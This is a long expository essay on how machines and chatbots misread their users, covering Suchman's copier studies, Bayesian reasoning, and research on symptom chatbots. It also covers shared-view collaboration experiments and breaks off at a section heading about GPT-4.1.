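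Novices also had to make their own repairs with other software of the period. Frohlich, Drew and Monk (1994), in *Management of Repair in Human-Computer Interaction*, studied recordings of pairs using a database system called Sales and Marketing Information. When users saw a pause or the computer's response to a request as a sign of trouble, they tried to make the computer undo what it had done, redo an earlier request or carry out a new one. The copier pairs tried the last two when they raised the handler again or returned to the form. They never thought to undo anything, because they didn't know that lowering the handler had reversed a step.

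## Two misunderstandings the copier could not detect

When users closed the wrong cover, the sensors registered that the handler had moved. Suchman describes two other kinds of breakdown in which the copier's state looked correct. In a *false alarm*, the user finds evidence of an error when none has occurred. In a *garden path*, the user makes an error that neither the user nor the copier detects, because its visible effect looks correct.

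### One copy instead of five

One pair wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. They copied the first page from the glass, and a single sheet came out. The instruction on the display was to slide the document cover to the right. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. The other checked the output tray, looked back at the display, and after a long pause asked, "What do we do then?" They studied the screen but found no answer.

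Nothing had gone wrong. Two-sided copies required an unbound master copy first, and the sheet in the tray was its first page. The rules in Fikes's notes also required a master for making several collated copies (complete sets with the pages in order) of a bound original, so the users needed one for two reasons. In either case, the first stage produced one copy, whatever number the user had entered on the form.

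Still, it was reasonable to expect five copies. Under the same rules, a user who wanted five one-sided, uncollated copies would have skipped the master, and the copier would have made all five at once. The program had chosen between these procedures based on the pair's answers, and a single sheet was correct when making a master but would have been a fault when copying the page directly.

Suchman explains that people judge whether an action has worked by comparing the result with the one they expected, so in a procedure with several stages they have to know which results are final. Between people, a new instruction usually implies that the last step was done correctly. The new instruction on the screen implied this to the pair, but the output tray implied that they had done the step wrong. The instruction also didn't answer their question, because they wanted to know how to fix a problem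 and it gave the next step as if nothing had gone wrong.

### What the pair could not see

The program had no error to correct, because the copier's state showed that it had made one copy and the plan called for one. The mistake was in the users' expectations, which no sensor could register. Suchman says they attributed a misunderstanding to the machine when they had misunderstood the procedure themselves.

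The designers had tried to prevent this by including an overview of both stages in the first two displays for the job. But the pair saw it before they had any reason to wonder about missing copies, and it was no longer on the screen when they got stuck. An earlier display had also mentioned, in brackets, that pressing Start would produce "a copy", which was accurate but easy to miss.

The pair who had struggled with the latch came close to the same false alarm. After they copied their first page, one of them remembered that the copies were supposed to be two-sided. Her partner, who understood that there were two stages, said, "Well that's after we finish getting this," and explained that they were only making the originals to put in the document handler. The first user agreed at once.

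People can also lose track of the stages when they talk to each other. Suchman reprints a careers interview, recorded by Erickson and Shultz, in which a counsellor names the courses a student has finished and asks for the grades. He then begins naming the student's current courses in much the same way. When he says "English 101?", the student changes expression but doesn't answer. "That's what you've got now," the counsellor adds, and the student nods. The counsellor could see that the student was lost and knew enough about his own list to guess why.

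The copier's designers could have prevented the false alarm even though the machine couldn't detect it. Everyone who needed a master would reach the same display with a single sheet in the tray, so a line explaining that this was the first page of the master, and that the five copies would come later, would have been relevant to all of them. The trouble came at least as much from users not knowing the plan as from the machine's lack of access to them.

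### Waiting for the other four

The same pair finished the master, still unaware that it was a master. To explain the missing copies, they now supposed that the copier would produce the other four by itself, and they waited. They read aloud the display's instructions to place the next page on the glass if they had more to copy, and otherwise to lower the document handler. Eleven seconds later, nothing had happened. "So we start over for five?" one of them asked. The other guessed that they would have to do it five times.

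The program was waiting for the users to lower the handler, which would have indicated that there were no more pages and started the second stage. Suchman suggests that the instruction to lower it looked unimportant to users who thought they had finished. She compares this step to putting away the bowls after baking a cake, which can't affect how the cake turns out.

Suchman also draws on research by Amerine and Bilmes into how people follow instructions. When the result surprises them, people prefer to look for a fault in how they carried out the instructions, and they may reinterpret the instructions until they conclude that they hadn't followed them. The pair using the copier did something similar when the display described a cycle to repeat for each page and they began to read it as one to repeat for each copy.

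If they had acted on this theory, they would have turned a false alarm into a real error. The program could not tell one page from another, so it would have accepted every repeated page as the next page of a longer document. After four more rounds, the master would have contained the whole document five times, and the second stage would have made five copies of that master.

Suchman doesn't print what the pair did next, but they evidently reached the second stage, because about 130 lines later in the transcript they are using the document handler and the display shows an instruction to remove their finished copies.

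### One page taken for the whole document

In the garden path, a different pair wanted four copies of an unbound three-page document. The document handler was designed to take all the pages together, but one of the users put in only the first page.

The designers had foreseen this mistake too. The display told users to place "all of your originals" in the handler and explained why. Suchman found no evidence that the pair had read this instruction. She infers that they thought they already knew what to do, because earlier copiers took pages one at a time on the glass. She argues that people consult instructions when they have a problem, and that this probably explains much of designers' common complaint that users ignore instructions.

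The table follows what happened next:

| What the user did | What she took it to mean | What the program registered | What the next display told her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put page 1 in the handler | Page 1 is ready to copy | Paper in the handler | Press Start to produce 4 copies |
| Selected Start | Make four copies of page 1 | Start selected, then copying finished | The copies are done, so remove the originals |
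| Took out page 1 | Make room for page 2 | No paper in the handler | Remove the copies from the output tray |
| Put in page 2 | Page 2 is ready to copy | Paper in the handler | Remove the originals |

When the copies came out, the user asked, "So it made four of the first?" She looked at the display, which confirmed that the copier had made the copies, and said, "Okay." The display didn't specify what the copier had copied, so it fitted both her view of the job and the program's. She then held the second page over the handler and asked, "Does it say to put it in yet?" Suchman points out that the user was now sure what the next instruction would be and unsure only when it would appear. She put the page in without waiting for the instruction.

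The program still treated the first job as unfinished. In the procedure on Fikes's slides for a similar job, the program shows the closing message only when the document handler and the output tray are both empty, and it checks the handler first. Removing page 1 emptied the handler, so the program went on to the output tray. Once page 2 was in the handler, the program repeated its instruction to remove the originals.

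The user began to read this instruction aloud, stopped after "Remove the original", and said she had moved the original and put in the second one. She had reinterpreted "remove" as moving one page out of the way for the next, so the instruction seemed to confirm what she had just done. She now expected the copier to copy page 2, while the program was waiting for her to take page 2 out.

The error had done little damage so far. Even if her method had worked, she would only have had to sort three stacks of copies by hand. But by the time the job stalled, the mistake was several steps back, and everything she had done since followed sensibly from it. Garden paths in conversation are hard to repair for the same reason. According to Suchman, people who discover one may not be able to tell where the misunderstanding began, and may have to start again.

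### Who could have caught it

Suchman argues that the question "So it made four of the first?" would have revealed the mistake to any human observer who knew the copier, because "the first" implies that the document has more than one page. The user was also asking for confirmation, which gave a listener a natural opportunity to tell her she could put all the pages in together. An observer who missed this would have had another chance to notice the mistake when she held the second page over the handler.

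The user had a human observer beside her, a partner who had just shown her where to find the Start button on the screen. In the printed transcript, the partner never questions the single page. The partner was also new to the machine and presumably shared the user's idea of how copiers work.

Catching the mistake required hearing the remark and knowing that the handler took whole documents. The partner could hear the remark but probably didn't know this about the handler. The program's instructions contained that fact, but the program had no access to the remark. The copier therefore did worse than an experienced colleague would have, but not necessarily worse than anyone else in the room.

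### When two situations produce the same signal

Suppose one user has a one-page letter and another has the first page of a three-page report. Each puts a sheet in the handler and presses Start, and the copier's sensors register the same thing for both. Any program that relies only on those readings has to treat the two users alike, even though one needs a warning. A better plan or a faster computer would not help without further evidence.

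The same limit appears in the mathematics of systems that must act on incomplete information. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives*, a 2017 paper on choosing sensors for such systems, includes the formal constraint that two states must produce the same observation if no available sensor can distinguish them. A designer can also require that two states never produce the same observation, and then has to find sensors that distinguish them.

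Bayes' rule extends the argument to degrees of confidence. For each competing explanation, we multiply its probability before the new evidence (the prior) by how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true (the likelihood). An explanation's new probability is its own product divided by the sum of all the products.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that in 10% of the cases where there is paper in the handler, the user has loaded only the first page of a longer document. In the other 90%, the whole document is there. The sensor is certain to detect paper in both cases, so both likelihoods are 1:

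(1 × 0.10) ÷ (1 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90) = 0.10

The probability that pages are missing stays at 10% after the reading. It would also stay at 10% if both likelihoods were 0.5, because equal likelihoods leave the probability unchanged. More signals of this kind don't help either. A user with missing pages was just as likely to press Start as a user with a complete document, so pressing Start gave the program no new evidence that the document was complete.

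Now suppose that someone hears the user ask, "So it made four of the first?" Perhaps 30% of users who had loaded only the first page would make a remark like this, compared with 1% of the others:

(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 0.77

The remark raises the probability of missing pages from 10% to about 77%, because it is thirty times more likely if pages are missing than under the other explanation. It is strong evidence even though most users in this position wouldn't say anything like it.

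The copier's program treated any paper in the handler as the document to be copied. Although the program did not use probabilities, this was equivalent to a prior of 100%, which Bayes' rule can never reduce. A microphone would therefore have been useless unless the programmers had also allowed for the possibility that the paper was something else.

The user's reasoning had a similar flaw. The message that the copies were done would have appeared whether or not she had loaded the document properly, so it shouldn't have made her more confident that she had. Suchman quotes a classroom example from Amerine and Bilmes in which children doing a science experiment came to believe that one of two equivalent pans of water was "luckier". A child who had to use the other pan succeeded, but the class still stopped using that pan. Since the children could succeed with either pan, success with the "lucky"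 one was no evidence that it was luckier.

Language models have the same limit when they infer goals from actions. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, includes excerpts from a model's reasoning about tasks such as stacking lettered blocks. In one excerpt, the model had been given a single action that didn't distinguish between the possible goals, so it rated them all equally likely. In another, three actions had put block A on block S and block C on block A, and the model picked the goal that contained this stack. The first response was sensible, and the copier's program had no equivalent way of leaving the question open.

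What a person says can help identify their goal when their actions fit more than one. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a person boiling water while a robot helps in the kitchen. The water could be for rice or pasta, but the person has also asked for "a quick Italian dinner", so the robot treats pasta as more likely and fetches some. Their method, which combines evidence from actions and language, made significantly fewer mistakes than the methods they compared it with. It also has the robot ask a question when the expected information outweighs the disruption of interrupting.

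### Would one more test have fixed it?

One could object that the garden path was just a missing feature, since the designers could have added a test for whether there was more than one page in the handler. Suchman agrees in a footnote that such a test is easy to imagine, but replies that observers learn what users intend from their talk, and that a test is essentially an alternative to hearing it. She adds that other versions of the problem would be "more and less amenable to testing".

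The copier could probably have supported a page count. Fikes explains in his slides that the handler took in each sheet, copied it and returned it, and that a copy was complete when all the sheets had come back. None of the fields he names is a page count, but a machine that could detect when every sheet had returned presumably needed little more to count them.

Counting the sheets wouldn't have shown for certain whether pages were missing, though. People often copy a single sheet, and a rule requiring more than one would have stopped all of them. Still, finding exactly one sheet is better evidence of missing pages than just finding paper. If 30% of the users who load their documents correctly have only one page, then in the example above a count of one raises the probability of missing pages from 10% to about 27%. That might justify showing a question on the screen, but not refusing to copy.

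The form offered a better test because it included the question "About how many images are to be copied?", and under Fikes's rules the program could not choose a plan without an answer. If a user had entered three and the handler had then fed only one sheet, comparing the two numbers would have exposed the mistake. But a user who expected to copy one page at a time might well have entered one. When the test did work, it would be because the user had entered information about the document, which supports Suchman's point that the evidence has to come from the user.

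The existing sensors would also have become more informative as the job went on. When the user put in page 2, paper returned to the handler after the copying had finished and before anyone had emptied the output tray. Suppose 60% of users with missing pages would do this, and 10% of other users. The probability of missing pages would then rise from 10% to 40%, without a microphone or a page count. The 2026 paper *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* is about moments like this, when a person's actions are most useful for distinguishing between their possible goals. The copier's program only checked whether the handler was empty, so it treated page 2 as an original that the user had failed to remove.

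At 40%, the sensible response would have been to ask whether there were more pages. A wrong guess would have delayed the user by a few seconds, whereas the instruction to remove the originals left her stuck. One prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) gives a model a single interpretation of what a customer wants and has it choose the next action. Doing the same for each interpretation of the copying job would show that a user with a one-page letter should take it out, while a user with a three-page report should put in the remaining pages together.

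Suchman is right that a test is a substitute for hearing the user, but it can be a good enough one. The designers only needed to know whether this user had more pages, not everything she was thinking, and they could probably have found out with a question at the right moment. Her reply is therefore a weak argument that they could not have dealt with this garden path, though she doesn't quite claim that.

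Her reply is stronger for mistakes that nobody has foreseen. Someone has to think of a mistake before writing a test for it, but a user's remark can reveal one that the listener has never considered. In her 1986 talk, Suchman describes users' remarks as her richest source of information about what they were trying to do, ahead of their visible actions. Their questions showed her which problem they were working on, even when the designers had not expected it.

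The false alarm is even harder to test for. When the single sheet came out, the copier was in the same state whether its users expected one copy or five, so no check of the machine could have found the misunderstanding. The program could have timed the long pause that followed, but users also pause to find their place in a book. Only the pair's talk clearly distinguished them from users who understood the procedure, and even that would have needed interpreting, because their first comment on the missing copies, "Okay, it gave us one copy here", sounds on its own like a report that everything was fine.

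## Members of the public describing symptoms to a chatbot

The copier had no microphone, so it couldn't use what its users said, though a great deal of it would have helped. By contrast, people describing their symptoms to a chatbot can tell it what they feel and what worries them, but they can't show it where the pain is.

### The four columns in a text chat

Suppose somebody at home has a stomach ache and asks a text-only chatbot about it. Suchman's four-column framework might record the first exchange like this:

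| User actions the chatbot cannot detect | User actions the chatbot can detect | Effects the user can see | Rationale behind them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winces and presses the right side of the stomach. Tells a partner that the same thing happened last week. Types a sentence about dinner and deletes it. | Sends a message about bad stomach pains that have lasted an hour. | A reply suggests indigestion. | The developer's instructions, the earlier text that the model still has access to, any stored notes about the user, and the model's training. |

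The model normally receives only the user's messages, so users can only report their symptoms, whereas Suchman's copier users could demonstrate a step but not report it.

The chatbot also misses much of what the user says aloud but doesn't type. The copier user who asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?", might never have typed that question to a chatbot, because she thought the job was going well. Similarly, someone who thinks their pain is indigestion has little reason to mention that it is on the right side.

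### What the user cannot see

Users have little access to the fourth column. Developers usually place instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message, and the chat window doesn't normally show them. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot with different instructions. One version had to ask a fixed set of questions in no more than six turns. Another only had to keep to health topics and provide a list of possible diagnoses. If the first version stopped asking questions, a user could easily conclude that it had enough information, when it might have just reached its turn limit.

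A language model can also take only a limited amount of text, called its context window, into account when it writes a reply. In a long conversation, the software may shorten or drop earlier messages to make room, even though the user can still see them on screen. Someone who mentioned an allergy at the start might reasonably assume that the model still has that information. The pair who had finished their master copy made the same kind of assumption about the copier.

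Some assistants also store notes from conversations and add them to later ones. Users can often view these notes in the settings, but a reply may not show which notes affected it. For example, a note that someone gets migraines could influence the advice about a new kind of headache.

### Ten scenarios, three models and a control group

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested what people achieve with a chatbot that receives only what they type. The team, based mainly at the University of Oxford, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 and asked them to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario.

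Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The scenarios ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They also included irrelevant details of lifestyle and medical history, so participants had to work out what was relevant.

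The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, which could use whatever they would normally use at home. For most, that was a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. The conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the doctors' list. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. Separately, they gave the full scenarios to the models and asked them the same two questions.

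| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which implies that somewhat under half of the control group named one. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do.

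The control group may have done better because a web page about gallstones describes where the pain usually is, and readers can compare that with everything they know about their own case. In a chat, the model makes the comparison, and its only information about the case is what the user has typed. The study didn't test this explanation.

The models averaged 94.9% when given a complete description written by doctors, so this isn't an estimate of how they would do with a patient. The scoring also favoured long lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so part of the gap may come from people giving shorter answers.

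Written scenarios are very useful for studying access because the text contains everything the participant knows about the case. Researchers can compare it with the participant's messages to see exactly what the participant left out. The drawback is that participants did not have the symptoms they were describing. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, Ethan Goh of Stanford University points out that people may ask about their own health differently.

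### Where the right answers went missing

Bean and colleagues also found that GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 65.7% of conversations, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, an average of about 69%.

The success rate therefore fell in two stages, from about 95% when the models had the full scenario to 69% when they conversed with a participant, and then to under 35% in the participants' final answers. The second drop was larger, and it happened after the right suggestion had already appeared on the screen. Only the first drop can be due to the model's limited access to the situation.

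The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out some of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either because the model asked or without prompting. In the other nine, the participant apparently never gave the model the missing information.

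The Star reports that about half the time, mistakes seemed to result from "user error". That description puts the responsibility on the user and goes further than the count of 16 in 30, which covers incomplete first messages, not the causes of wrong answers. Andrew Bean told the newspaper that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

In one gallstones conversation, a participant told Command R+ about "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Both sides contributed to the problem, since the user could have filled the gap by giving those details, and the model should have asked for them before suggesting anything. The transcripts show that information was missing, but not how much of the blame belongs to each side.

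Some mistakes had little to do with missing details. In two conversations, the model focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In two others, it began with correct suggestions and added wrong ones when the participant gave more information. One conversation included both part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number, although all the participants were in the UK. A person in the room would have known which country they were in, but even without knowing this, the model had enough information to avoid giving the same user numbers from two different countries.

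### Suggestions that users did not take up

The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants gave in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random. More access to the patient might have reduced the models' wrong suggestions, but it wouldn't have shown users which of the remaining suggestions to believe.

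Participants had little information for judging a reply, and didn't know which model they were using. One explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident", guessing at the reasoning in the fourth column from the tone of the third. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two raters used a scale for doctors' conversational skills to assess some of the longest conversations in the Oxford data. When a model failed to respond, one rater took it for a technical fault and the other called it "hostile". The copier's users also had to guess what silence meant.

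People using GPT-4o were less likely than the control group to name a relevant condition, but they were about as confident in their answers and more willing to recommend chatbots for medical purposes. Many of them had made a mistake that nothing on the screen showed, as had the copier user who loaded one page of three.

Some participants caught the model's mistakes. In a conversation about renal colic, the pain caused by kidney stones, Llama 3 at first misinterpreted the symptoms, but the participant corrected it and reached the right conclusion. The participant could do this because the mistake was visible in the reply.

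### What people choose to report

Two participants with the subarachnoid haemorrhage scenario got opposite advice from GPT-4o. One described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and eyes that hurt in the light. The model suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended resting in a dark room. The other described much the same symptoms but wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and the model recommended going to the emergency room.

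Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistent answers to similar messages. It also shows selective reporting, because only the second participant mentioned that the headache was sudden, an important sign of a bleed. The first participant had read the same scenario and presumably didn't realise that the word "sudden" mattered. Still, the model had enough information to give the first participant a better answer. A stiff neck and sensitivity to light are warning signs in themselves, and its reply to the second participant named meningitis as a possible cause. It could at least have asked the first one how the headache began.

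Patients often don't know which symptoms are important, which is one reason doctors interview them. But people also leave things out because they already have a theory. Several participants mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which invited the model to discuss stress instead of the whole set of symptoms. One participant deliberately held back some details to check the model's suggestions against later. This was a sensible test, but it gave the model less evidence to base its suggestions on.

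Users may also pass on other people's opinions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (February 2026) tested OpenAI's health guidance feature, launched the month before, on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variations. In some variations, a friend or relative played down the symptoms. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the finding that, in borderline cases, this raised the odds of a changed recommendation by a factor of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and that most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A reassuring relative may also sway a doctor, but the doctor can look at the patient before deciding whether the reassurance is justified, whereas a text-only chatbot can't check the symptoms or the reassurance because it receives both as text from the user.

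### Why simulated patients gave the wrong picture

Testing a chatbot on people is slow and expensive, so researchers sometimes use a second language model to play the patient. Bean and colleagues also tried this. They gave GPT-4o a scenario and told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, use lay language and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients consulted each of the same three models ten times per scenario, for a total of 300 conversations.

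The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the human participants. Their results were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. If they had been a good guide, people would have scored about ten points higher on scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher, giving a regression slope near 1. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01 for GPT-4o, −0.17 for Llama 3 and −0.01 for Command R+, which indicates no relationship. For choosing a course of action, they were between 0.20 and 0.33, which indicates a weak relationship.

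The most likely explanation is that the simulation removed most of the difficulty it was supposed to measure. A simulated patient has the full scenario in its context window every time it writes a message. Telling it to have no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it learned in training, so it may still select the details a doctor would want. The prompt told it not to add symptoms but gave it no reason to forget one, decide that stress was the cause, or hold something back as a test. It was also probably better than most people at choosing among the suggestions it received.

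Using one model for every patient also made the simulated patients vary much less than the human participants did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

Even under these favourable conditions, the success rate was well below the 95% that the models achieved when given the scenario directly. Some information or correct answers were evidently lost even when one language model was talking to another.

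Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical licensing benchmark questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right.

### Newer models on written cases

The three models in the Oxford study date from 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the version of GPT-4o that participants used. A company spokesperson, citing internal data, told the newspaper that newer models were far less likely to make mistakes in potentially urgent situations.

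Published tests from 2026 gave more mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health handled classic emergencies such as strokes correctly, but recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of all the emergencies tested. The test format can account for part of such a failure rate. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared a restrictive exam-style format with one in which models replied freely to messages written the way patients write. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, chose the right level of urgency in 63.6% of cases with the exam format and 70.1% with the natural messages. The comparison did not include ChatGPT Health.

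In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported that GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. It was also the most consistent when researchers repeated a question. But all three models underestimated the urgency of some cases and missed some warning signs.

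These tests measure how well a model interprets a message that somebody has prepared for it. In the Oxford study's terms, they test models working alone. A better score doesn't show that users will type the right details or recognise the right answer.

### Chatbots that interview the patient

Breda and colleagues came closer to testing the whole exchange, because their participants described their own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 people completed at least one conversation. The study used five versions of the chatbot. The simplest let the user lead, as ordinary chat assistants usually do. The other four interviewed the user, two with standard medical history questions and two with questions the model chose.

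To measure accuracy, the researchers asked participants what diagnosis a healthcare provider had given them, then checked whether it was among the chatbot's top five. The four versions that interviewed users were on average about 28% more accurate than the version that let users lead, and each was significantly better on its own. This is the best evidence here that unasked questions matter, because participants were randomly assigned to a version.

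The versions based on standard medical questions reached 77.5% accuracy and those that chose their own during the conversation reached 72.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Preparing questions in advance was therefore at least no worse. That is mildly encouraging for the approach of the copier's designers, who also tried to anticipate what would matter. But their program mostly gave instructions, whereas a medical history consists of questions, which a patient can answer with something the designer never thought of.

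For 517 of the conversations, two clinicians each read the transcript, without the chatbot's diagnoses, and listed five of their own. The chatbot's list was more likely to include the reported diagnosis, with an odds ratio of 2.56. When both had access only to the transcript, the model interpreted it better than the clinicians did. Its advantage was greatest when the clinicians weren't confident in their lists. Breda and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned which illnesses are most common, and this knowledge is especially useful when there is little other evidence. But the clinicians couldn't ask their own questions or examine anyone, so the result doesn't show how the chatbot compares with a visit to the doctor.

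*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history was the one they finally accepted. This suggests that written and spoken information is often enough for a diagnosis when somebody knows what to ask. However, the doctors were in the same room as their patients and may have used what they saw to decide which questions to pursue.

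Sensors could supply some of the information that users don't type. Breda and colleagues found that Fitbit measurements, such as heart rate during sleep, shifted in the days before people reported symptoms of a respiratory infection. Some of these changes were too slight for wearers to feel, so they couldn't have mentioned them. The researchers analysed the measurements separately from the diagnoses, and they used the chatbot's diagnoses to decide who had an infection, so the finding doesn't show that the data would make the chatbot's advice more accurate.

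Only 1,228 of the participants, about 9%, reported a usable diagnosis, and some may have remembered it wrongly. The base model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is also no longer new. OpenAI told the newspaper that current ChatGPT models were roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question than the version in the Oxford study. Without the original rate, it is hard to tell whether they ask often.

Google has also tried a history-taking chatbot on 98 patients at a hospital, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). Physicians watched every chat and never had to stop one under the safety rules set beforehand, but they made corrections or additions in up to six chats. Without a comparison group, the trial can't show whether the chatbot did better or worse than a person taking the history. The patients also had an advantage over people using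 a chatbot at home, because a doctor could step in.

Neither Google study repeats the Oxford comparison between what a chatbot suggested and what its users concluded. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, so a case could count as a success even if the user believed the wrong item on the list. Interviewing patients can reduce the first of the two losses in the Oxford study, but about half of the chatbot's correct suggestions in that study were missing from users' conclusions.

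## A puzzle solved with and without a shared view

None of the symptom chatbots could see the people they were advising, so those studies can't show how much difference a view would have made. To find out, researchers have to give only some helpers a view and keep everything else the same. Robert Kraut, Susan Fussell, Darren Gergle and their colleagues did this with pairs of people. In 2026, another team adapted one of their tasks so that a language model could be one of the partners.

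These experiments concern a *shared view*, an arrangement in which a helper can see the work of the person they are helping.

### Repairing a bicycle at a distance

Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, describe early studies that looked for the benefits of seeing the other person's face and neglected views of the objects the pairs were discussing. The studies compared pairs who could only hear each other with pairs who were face to face or on a video link. The pairs had to describe things such as objects or directions to each other, and the researchers concluded that visual information was unimportant for this.

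Later researchers pointed the camera at the work. *Visual Information as a Conversational Resource in Collaborative Physical Tasks* (Kraut, Fussell and Siegel, 2003) cites a 1993 study in which people working on a shared object could switch between video feeds. They spent most of their time looking at the object instead of each other's faces. Seeing faces helps in some circumstances, such as when people aren't speaking their native language. But for physical tasks, the evidence favours a view of the work, though much of that evidence comes from comparing separate studies.

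Kraut and colleagues tried this with bicycle repairs, such as attaching a saddle. In their first experiment, 60 students did three repairs, either alone or with advice from an expert in another room. Those with an expert did better repairs and took 7.5 minutes on average, compared with 16.5 for those working alone. Some of the experts could only talk to the student, while others also had video from a camera on the student's head. The video made no measurable difference to the speed or quality of the repairs.

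Video did affect the conversation. Without it, students more often described what they were holding or had just finished, and experts offered less unrequested help. When a student described how the repair was going, experts followed with help 56% of the time with video and 42% without. Kraut and colleagues explain that without video, students had to describe their progress just to keep the expert informed, so a description was less likely to mean they were stuck.

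In the second experiment, 25 people each did one repair with a helper beside them, one with a helper connected by video and one with a helper connected by sound only. Repairs took about 9 minutes with the helper beside them and about 13 minutes in each of the other conditions. Video was a poor substitute for being there, partly because the camera showed only what the worker's head was pointing at. Pairs repeatedly had to establish what they could both see. One worker held up a part and said, "Look at this," and the helper replied, "Look at what?" Remote helpers also couldn't point at anything. Kraut and colleagues recommend making clear to each person what the other can see.

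### Changing only the view

A helper in the same room can both see the work and point at it, so the bicycle experiments can't isolate the effect of seeing. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell used a computer puzzle to isolate it. A Worker had eight pieces on the screen and had to arrange four of them in a pattern. Only a Helper could see the target pattern, and the Helper gave instructions by voice. The software could show the Helper the Worker's area live, after a delay or not at all.

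The 2004 experiment used 12 pairs. Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) report three more experiments in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*. The first repeated the same comparison and found almost the same times. Each pair solved puzzles with every type of view in its experiment, so the results don't depend on which pairs happened to be quicker.

| Experiment | What the Helper could see of the Worker's area | Average time per puzzle |
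|---|---|---|
| 2004, 12 pairs | All of it, live | 52 seconds |
| | All of it, three seconds late | 70 seconds |
| | Nothing | 77 seconds |
| 2013, 32 pairs | All of it, live | 50 seconds |
| | Still images that the Worker chose to send | 73 seconds |
| 2013, 24 pairs | All of it, live | 55 seconds |
| | An area the size of four pieces | 59 seconds |
| | An area the size of one piece | 68 seconds |
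| | Nothing | 92 seconds |

A live view cut solving time by about a third, and even a view the size of one piece cut it by about a quarter. But a three-second delay removed most or all of the benefit. People time their words to what the other person is doing, and a late picture no longer matches the conversation. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, likewise found that pairs building Lego models were much slower when the person giving instructions couldn't see the builder's workspace.

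The view was most useful when the pieces were hard to describe. In one of the 2013 experiments, some pairs had plain-coloured pieces and others had tartan ones. Without a view, the pairs with tartan pieces took much longer, but with a live view the difference almost disappeared. When the software rotated the Helper's picture so that it no longer matched the Worker's, words such as "left" meant different things to the two people, and the average time rose from 37 seconds to 86.

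### How people made up for a missing view

In the 2004 experiment, pairs without a shared view used more than twice as many words as pairs with a live one, after allowing for the time they took. Most of the extra talk came from the Workers. Their own screens were the same in every condition, but the researchers told each pair in advance what the Helper would be able to see. The Workers evidently took this into account and described what the Helper would have seen with a shared view.

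In the 2013 transcripts, when a pair had a live view, the Worker could just move the right piece, and the Helper would immediately explain where to put it. In a pair without one, the Helper described a tartan piece, and the Worker asked whether it had just one of the stripes. The Worker then said, "I got it", which could have meant that they had understood the description or that they had found the piece. The Helper kept describing the piece until the Worker confirmed again, and only then moved on to its position.

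This extra grounding took time, but it worked. Pairs solved the vast majority of puzzles correctly with or without a shared view, so the researchers measured speed instead of errors.

### The same kind of puzzle with GPT-4.1

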